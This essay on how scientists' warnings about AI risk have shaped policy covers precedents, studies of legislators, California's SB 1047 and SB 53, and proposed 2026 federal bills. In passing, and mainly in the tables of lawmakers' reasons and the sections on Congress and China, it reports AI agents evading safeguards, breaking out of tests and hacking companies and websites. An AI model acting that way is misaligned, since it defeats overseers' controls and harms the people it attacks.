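These six cases don't show how often scientists' warnings succeed, because they are well known for their dramatic results or because their authors were famous, and most warnings are not remembered this way. Suppose scientists issued 100 serious warnings, of which 20 led to a law. If people remember half of those 20 but only one in ten of the other 80, they will remember ten successes and eight failures, and will think that more than half of all warnings succeed. People can also underestimate the success rate, because they forget dangers that officials quietly removed. When Grace asked Wellerstein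 for other cases in which people had foreseen a problem many years ahead and done something useful, he could offer only predictions of nuclear missiles and the hydrogen bomb, which had mostly led governments to invest in those weapons.

There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the five features. Five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Each outcome also had causes outside the table, such as a world war or a change of Soviet leader.

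### What AI has in common with each case

AI most resembles the atomic bomb in the rivalry between countries. Hinton argued in 2023 that China would carry on if America stopped. His argument is similar to the physicists' fear of Germany, and it may prove just as hard to check. Telling a government that a technology is overwhelmingly powerful can also make the government want it, but it would take separate evidence to show whether AI warnings have sped up a race.

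Like Ehrlich, Christiano gave a near date for a catastrophe and relied on a steep trend that might not continue. But he also gave odds, which Ehrlich did not, and made them depend on what companies do. He is therefore less exposed to the false-alarm effect if the date passes without a catastrophe.

AI researchers have often invoked Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute held a conference there in 2017 and published principles for AI, six years before its pause letter. As in 1974, the warnings come from people who do the research, and relatively few organisations can do the most advanced work. But Berg's group could appeal directly to colleagues who depended on their good opinion and on public grants. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* turned to a government instead, because their companies answer to investors and compete with each other. An Asilomar-style remedy would let most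 AI research continue under precautions that increase with the risk, which is closer to Amodei's proposals than to a prohibition.

The warnings about nuclear winter are the closest precedent for warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In both cases, nobody can safely test the worst outcome, experts disagree about the models or reasoning behind it, and rival governments hold most of the power to prevent it. Unlike Sagan, AI scientists can point to a real event on a smaller scale, the July 2026 breach, though it can't show how likely an AI takeover is.

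Hinton and Christiano, like Hansen, have described a danger from a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on. Hansen's experience suggests that being broadly right, famous and early isn't enough to get a remedy adopted when it is expensive and companies have nothing else to sell.

The ozone case is a more hopeful comparison for AI because, as with ozone-depleting chemicals, a few companies make the product and governments know who they are. But AI has no comparable substitute yet. A refrigerator with a safer gas keeps food just as cold, while no company can buy an AI system that is as capable as today's best and known to be safe. Bengio's LawZero is trying to build such a system. If its systems are safer but much less capable, companies will have little reason to switch unless a law requires it.

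## Do lawmakers act on warnings about AI?

Few legislators are experts on AI. Researchers have run experiments on officials to learn what catches their attention and what changes their decisions.

### Experiments on officials

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. A think tank worked with them and invited the legislators to a webinar. Some offices received a story, others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group read only about the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also presented AI as either a contest between countries or an ethical problem.

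Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report that emails with expert information made legislators' offices 28% more likely to engage than control emails did, and emails with stories made them 34% more likely. An office counted as engaged if someone clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. For example, if 10% of the control offices had engaged, the figures would have been 12.8% for offices sent expert information and 13.4% for those sent stories, so the two worked about equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators of both parties responded to emails about ethical issues as much as to emails about economic ones. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more.

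A scientist who wants a legislator's attention can therefore expect a vivid case to work at least as well as a fact sheet. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and an assistant may have made it. The emails also came from a think tank rather than a Nobel laureate, and they dealt with competition and ethics rather than extinction.

Officials sometimes change what they do after learning about research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In one, mayors were willing to pay to see the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued larger studies more, which suggests they cared about quality. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. Towns whose mayors heard this were ten percentage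 points more likely to send such letters.

That is a large effect for one piece of information, but the conditions were close to ideal. A reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one without a legislature, and researchers had already measured how well it works. Nobody has measured how well a law would prevent an AI takeover, and some of the world's richest companies may oppose such a law. The result from Hjort and colleagues is better read as evidence of how much research can influence policy under favorable conditions.

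A legislator who wants to act on a warning about AI also needs colleagues' votes. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes preparing briefings on 16 real bills for a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 members and chose at random who received which information. The interviewer concludes that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If so, scientists may have more influence by spending an hour with the one senator whom others trust on technology than by lecturing a hundred lawmakers.

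Whether lawmakers act on a warning may also depend on who gives it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They found that legislators deferred to experts who seemed nonpartisan, especially academics, and that this helped the parties cooperate. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and AI became linked to issues that already divided the parties. Only about 2% of the offices they contacted took part, and they chose laws that had passed, so their cases can't show how often legislators listened to academics and then rejected a bill.

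### Local officials before and after the first warnings

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, towns and cities, spanning the first wave of AI warnings. The first covered 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second covered another 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, so a change in the mix of parties can't explain the increase.

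Officials also became more pessimistic about the distant future. The share who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, a far larger change than chance would produce. Their expectations of what AI would do between 2025 and 2050 did not reliably change. Although they had come to agree that AI should be regulated, their support for particular policies, such as audits of hiring software, did not reliably change either.

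The survey can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which came out between the two rounds and which Hatz and colleagues consider the more likely cause. They also surveyed different people in each round. The extinction statement probably came out while officials were still answering the second round, so comparing replies from before and after it would roughly test its effect. With a few hundred people in each group, that comparison could detect only a large effect.

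Local officials have little power over companies like OpenAI, and 57% of those surveyed thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI within a few years. Half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. If members of Congress felt the same way in 2023, a warning would have given them a reason to hold a hearing long before they were ready to defend a bill.

### Evidence that a warning caused a policy

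Officials can respond to a warning without committing themselves to much. They can hold a hearing, where they only have to listen, or a summit, which usually ends in a declaration that no court can enforce. Companies may make voluntary promises, but they risk only some embarrassment if they break them, because only binding rules carry penalties.

Any of these may follow a warning without resulting from it. Five kinds of evidence help to tell the difference:

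- **Timing.** The warning has to come before the decision. So does everything else in that month's news, which makes timing necessary but weak.
- **Citation.** A law, speech or official report names the warning. Politicians also quote scientists to support decisions they have already made.
- **Lawmakers' own accounts.** The people responsible explain what moved them. They may forget, or prefer a flattering explanation.
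- **Changes to a draft.** A clause appears that scientists had asked for and earlier versions lacked. This is the hardest evidence to produce for show.
- **No stronger rival cause.** Nothing else, such as an incident, a new product or an election, explains the decision better.

### The 2023 statements and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech the week before the summit, he read the statement aloud to explain why governments should prepare for the worst. At Bletchley Park on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

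Sunak cited the statement, and the timing is consistent with it having prompted the summit, but his earlier meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei is a serious alternative explanation. He met the three in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and their joint account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. All three then signed the statement. Sunak's government had also promised £100 million in April for a taskforce on advanced AI, and it wanted Britain to lead in regulating a new industry. The statement probably influenced the summit's topic more than Britain's decision to hold it.

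The Bletchley summit produced no binding rules, but leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Governments also commissioned the report that Bengio chairs, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. The American institute continued under the next president, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Even if a summit's declaration changes nothing, the summit can lead to an organisation that later laws can use.

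President Joe Biden issued the first binding American rule two days before the summit. His order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of its safety tests. Biden had met AI researchers that summer, but his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's story is consistent with Schiff and Schiff's finding about narratives, but it provides little evidence that scientists caused the order. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

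The EU's AI Act now contains rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT is a better explanation for them than the pause letter. The members of the European Parliament leading the work had circulated proposals for such rules in mid-March 2023, about a week before the letter. In April, a dozen members answered it with a letter of their own, agreeing that powerful AI needed political attention and promising rules for general-purpose models. No government imposed the moratorium that the pause letter called for.

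### California's two bills

In 2024, Hinton and Bengio backed a California bill called SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction risk from AI. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

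The link between the warnings and this bill is unusually direct, because people who had issued the warnings also helped write and promote it. But in August 2024, after Anthropic and others asked for amendments, legislators weakened the draft by dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Other well-known computer scientists, including LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, opposed the bill.

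Hinton and Bengio helped get SB 1047 through both chambers of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Without dismissing the danger, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked Li and two others to lead a group of experts on the subject. The group reported in June 2025, Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow its advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law cites the group's recommendations. Judging by that citation and the changes to the draft, the group's report influenced SB 53 more clearly than any public warning did. One of the group's leaders had opposed the earlier bill, which probably helped.

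SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require companies to withhold dangerous models or to be able to shut a model down. The warnings did contribute to the law, because the expert group would not have existed without SB 1047 and its veto, but SB 53 left out much of what Hinton and Bengio had supported in the earlier bill.

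Congress nearly blocked California's SB 53 with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York and Illinois have since followed California, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. Their effect will depend on how officials carry them out. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53's implementation, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance worldwide. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the study, also co-led Newsom's expert group.

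### Congress after the summer of 2026

In Washington, warnings and incidents came at about the same time. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* on 15 September that several efforts by both parties had begun in the week since current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. He also thought the warnings had "breathed new life" into older bills. One of these, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme to test AI systems. They had introduced it a year earlier, so neither the summer's incidents nor the September warnings can have inspired its contents. Both senators had sat on the subcommittee that heard Bengio testify in 2023.

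Other legislators went further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a 23 September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department for AI. Eleven months earlier, Hinton and Bengio had called for only a conditional prohibition.

None of this activity led to a vote that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate bills, none with a timetable. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

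*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
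| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government standards, liability and limits on the speed of progress |
| Stage on 4 December | Revised bill | Introduced the day before | Discussion draft |

The warnings had the least influence on the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of an earlier draft by Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that she had backed that draft because of the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model, so she was responding to a disclosure about a particular system. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's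 order and SB 53. Legislators copy from earlier texts, so a revoked order and a vetoed bill can still shape a later one.

The case that warnings influenced the MONITOR Act is stronger. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), posted on 13 September, Senator Schiff wrote that AI experts and executives were warning of serious threats and that "We must heed their call". He also praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Amodei had made a similar proposal the day before. Targeted News Service dates Schiff's bill to 3 December, less than three months later.

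The bill also requires companies to get approval before they release a model, which Schiff had not mentioned in September. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The warnings may therefore explain why Schiff wrote a bill and wanted independent checks, while existing practice may explain the bill's main power, the approval requirement.

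The SAFE AI Act contains the best evidence that lawmakers borrowed an idea from public warnings. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with AI that improves itself, the two subjects of *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay. These provisions are much more specific than a general promise of safety. But the bill's sponsors could have taken the idea from campaigners, companies or their own staff, and only their correspondence or earlier drafts would show who suggested the clause.

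The sponsors cite incidents at least as often as scientists when they give their reasons. The table lists their reasons beside those that other legislators gave in 2026. The reasons come from the lawmakers' own statements, except for Hawley and Blumenthal's, which come from a letter that Solender quotes, and Trahan's, which LawAI reports. Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* gives the state legislators' reason, and Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives those of Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy.

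| Lawmakers | What they wanted | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Trahan | Forerunner of the FRONTIER Act | Mythos's hacking ability |
| Wiener and two other state legislators | A verified pact between companies to pace development | OpenAI's agents evaded safeguards and attacked another company |
| Adam Schiff | Federal legislation, including independent monitors | Warnings from experts and executives; rogue agents |
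| Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal testing of AI | Swarms of agents hacked public websites |
| Beyer | SAFE AI Act | Recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" |
| Jacobs | SAFE AI Act | Models broke out of tests and hacked companies |
| Maloy | SAFE AI Act | Companies should prove they have done their homework |

Five of the seven statements cited incidents and two cited experts. Seven statements are too few to generalise from, and a politician may find it easier to point to a crime than to a professor's forecast. Even so, campaigners also seem to have chosen incidents over experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter dated 16 September asking the Senate for binding standards and independent audits. The Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety both signed it. These organisations had recruited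 famous signatories in 2023, but now they based their case on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

Timing is a bigger obstacle than any disagreement about causes. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to begin, although its emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the act had become law on 4 December, the delayed measures would have applied from June 2028, nine months after the end of the period Amodei gave for a swarm.

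The White House can move faster than lawmakers. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Amodei proposed something close to this in September, and the government now expects all developers to do what one company had promised. But a later president could drop a White House deadline as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

### London and Beijing

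On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, warns that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

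That month, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. China's planning agency had said on 3 November that the country would speed up its AI legislation.

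Both texts repeat ideas that scientists introduced. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worried mainly about self-improving AI. But shared ideas are much weaker evidence of influence than a named source would be. By November 2026, an official could have taken these ideas from advisers, companies, foreign governments or newspapers. Both governments also had other motives, since Britain was preparing to lead the G20 and China wants a say in the rules that other countries write.

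The *Qiushi* essay may matter even though its origins are uncertain. American opponents of regulation often argue that China would carry on alone, as Hinton once argued about a halt. That argument is slightly weaker when an official Chinese journal takes the danger seriously, though the essay doesn't commit China to anything.

### Where the warnings have had most effect

The warnings have most visibly affected what officials discuss. Bengio testified in the Senate, Sunak quoted the extinction statement, and Schiff and Beyer cited experts' warnings when they explained why Congress should act. The warnings may also have influenced the wording of bills, especially provisions on monitors inside companies and limits on the speed of progress. Their influence is hardest to find in rules that companies already have to obey. California's law rests more openly on an expert assessment than on a warning,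 and AEI's description of the three state laws includes no limit on how fast companies may improve their models.

This pattern partly reflects what evidence is available. Politicians' speeches are public, but they bargain over clauses in private, so a warning that changed a clause may leave no public record. Still, the boldest demands did fail. Nobody imposed a pause in 2023, and SB 1047 became law only in a much weaker form. Public support for regulation was already high, so legislators who hesitated had other reasons, including fear of falling behind China and suspicion that large companies were asking for rules that suited them.

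Disclosures and incidents have moved officials further than scientists' warnings have. Axios reported that the Trump administration became a gatekeeper for new models after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. No signed statement had achieved that. The warnings may still have helped prepare officials to act, because someone who has heard of a danger can recognise it when something goes wrong. Senator Schiff wrote in September that he had been hearing about an existential threat from AI for years. He introduced the MONITOR Act less than five months after OpenAI disclosed the July breach.

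## Can a warning make governance worse?

People who believe a scientist's warning about AI don't always respond as the scientist hoped. Someone who hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to overturn governments could try to restrain it or try to get it first. Critics also suspect that warnings turn AI into a partisan issue, leave careful people feeling that nothing can be done, and help big companies write rules against small ones.

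### Fear as a reason to build

Fear of AI helped create two of the companies that now lead its development. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December, they helped found OpenAI, and backers promised $1 billion.

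Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, gives a related reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, says he came to believe that developers could change the risk by how they built AI. He argues that a careful company would attract the best researchers, and rivals would copy its safety practices to compete for them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

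The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race to improve safety and a race to superintelligence. Since Amodei admits that a company can set a good example from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason for Anthropic to lead.

Concern about the danger also brought Anthropic money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the company's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both are among the most influential funders of work on AI risk.

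Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra year of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If a careful company joins the race and brings dangerous AI two years closer, the world loses two years of that research, and the company's good practices must cut the risk by about 19% to offset that loss. Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that by November the company was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

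None of this shows that public warnings started the race. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and ChatGPT's success later gave investors a much simpler reason to spend. Altman made his case to Musk in a private email, as Einstein wrote privately to Roosevelt in 1939. If scientists had said nothing in public, powerful people could still have concluded that they should build first.

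The warnings have so far produced both talks and competition among rival states. In his open letter *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Bengio describes briefing the United Nations Security Council with Altman and Amodei around the start of October. In his essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but he also wants to keep restricting exports to China. As a discouraging precedent, Bengio recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

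### Whom would Amodei's rules burden?

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, described Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He said the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

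Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. A cost of $5 million a year would take half the budget of a company that spends $10 million, but 0.05% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require.

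Whether Amodei's proposals amount to regulatory capture depends on what each one does and whom it covers. The table lists the main ones, as his critics quote them, with a judgement of how each would affect a small developer and the leading companies.

| Proposal | Small developer, if the law covered it | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment whenever a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model | Heavy paperwork for a small staff | Light, since they already write long risk reports |
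| Mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders | Fees and delays | Moderate |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Very heavy | Substantial, because outsiders would see what a company might leave out |
| Government power to block releases, training and internal use | Rarely relevant to weak models | Potentially severe |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build later ones | Almost none | Substantial, because it slows their main work |
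| States free to pass stricter laws, with liability for harm unchanged | Many sets of rules to follow | More rules and more lawsuits |

The first three proposals fit Sacks's description if the law reaches small companies. The proposed waiting period does not, because it would apply only to a company whose model is well ahead of earlier ones. The last proposal does not fit either, because a large company that wanted protection would normally ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both measures.

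Much therefore depends on which models a law covers. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that today's leading models use about 100 times as much computing as the threshold.

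He has a point, because a startup that trains with 10²⁴ operations today and triples its computing every year would cross that threshold in just over two years. But legislators can fix this without abandoning the rules. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher, and Congress could also tie the threshold to the largest current models so that it rises with them.

A high line can also miss smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these, especially ones that people can download and alter. Suspicion of self-interest is strongest over downloadable models, known as open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that companies which keep their models closed stand to gain from closer scrutiny of those that don't. Developers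 can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so there is a real safety argument for stricter checks, though that argument also suits Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other critics complain that Amodei would restrain his own company too little. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than he wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how long such steps would delay two milestones.

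| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume that companies keep to the waits throughout the period of fastest progress. Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

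Sacks and Häggström could both be right, since a law can overburden startups while doing too little to restrain Anthropic. Both problems are more likely if legislators let the leading companies draft it. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). These critics want strict rules but object to the companies writing them.

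A company can also gain from having no binding rules. At the White House on 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. If a chief executive's warning leads only to promises, the company gets credit for candour and legislators feel less pressure to act.

Sacks also has interests. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was hypocritical, given that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. He has since launched his own political fund, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and other funds backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse people who warn about AI of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Motives are suspect on every side, which is a good reason to judge the provisions one by one.

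### Is fear of AI becoming partisan?

A warning can also make governance worse if one party adopts it and the other rejects it. A contested bill in Congress usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, so a bill that only one party supports tends to stall. If it passes, the other party may later repeal it.

In a YouGov poll for The Economist on 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is far too large to be chance, but one poll can't show whether it has grown. In October 2025, almost equal shares of all three groups had told Eom and colleagues that AI was at least somewhat risky. That is a much weaker judgment than calling the risks very serious, and people who agree that a risk exists can still disagree about how serious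 it is.

YouGov's question about human extinction provides better evidence of a change, because the gap between liberals' and conservatives' answers has widened by about 19 points since 2023.

Liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists, however, moved closer together between 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues also found that ideology was less closely related to support for federal funding of AI science than of climate science. But they finished their interviews in February 2025, so their results don't reflect the arguments of 2026. Similar ratings of the scientists also don't mean that people agree about the danger.

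Politicians have given their supporters reasons to split along party lines over AI warnings. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and Sacks suggested that the September resignation of an Anthropic researcher was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024. Trump supporters who know this may discount Amodei's warnings, as many of them discounted *Nature* after it endorsed Biden. In late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a "monumental political liability" in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House.

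The scientists' warnings are only one possible cause of the gap. Liberals may have grown more worried because a Republican president was friendly to the industry, and might have done so even if Hinton and Bengio had never spoken. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on AI and democracy, told the Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the rival camps had polarised the field.

So far, politicians are only partly divided over AI. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration on AI as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Its priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Not all of them fear extinction, and this range of concerns may help build support, because people can back the same rule for different reasons.

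Voters also disagree less about rules than about the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards. If three in ten adults are Republicans, more than half of Republicans must have been in favour, even if every non-supporter was a Republican. A scientist who wants votes from both parties might therefore do better to talk about the standards.

### Fatalism and resignation

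A warning can make people give up if it convinces them that disaster is coming whatever they do. The gloomy climate message that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested may have had this effect on some readers. But no study has followed people who heard AI researchers' warnings to see whether they became less active, and public support for regulation is evidence against widespread despair.

Despair can also lead to violence. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, an OpenAI executive was among those who blamed inflammatory talk of doom. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This single case can't show that the book or any warning caused the attack. Even so, scientists who describe a catastrophe have good reason to say which lawful responses might prevent it.

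The most direct account of fatalism comes from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his note, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon told *Time* that colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. This is one man's impression, but if it is accurate, belief in the race discouraged his colleagues more than belief in the danger did, because they thought their own company would achieve nothing by stopping.

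Bengio quoted Coxon's remark in his 8 October letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink, and told those who put safety first that it was time to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough because it could conflict with their main aim of shipping the next model. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time.

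He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, chiefly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He also had an interest in the outcome, because the letter invited readers to help LawZero and similar organisations, which he said lacked time and people.

One argument for staying is that resignations leave fewer careful people to make a company's next decisions. If 200 of its 1,000 researchers put safety first and half of those leave, their share falls from 20% to 11%. Employees can also press for change without leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies might be racing towards catastrophe. By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest internal models could no longer be released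 safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this and announced the training delay. His staff may have influenced him, though he presented the delay as the company's own initiative.

The effect of a resignation depends largely on the person's job. When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses a person who was making its models more capable, but when a researcher who tests for dangerous behaviour leaves, it loses a check. Bengio asks the same of both in his letter, but his argument is stronger for people who make models more capable. A researcher who tests models may still have more influence by leaving if the company ignores the results, since former employees can usually speak more freely.

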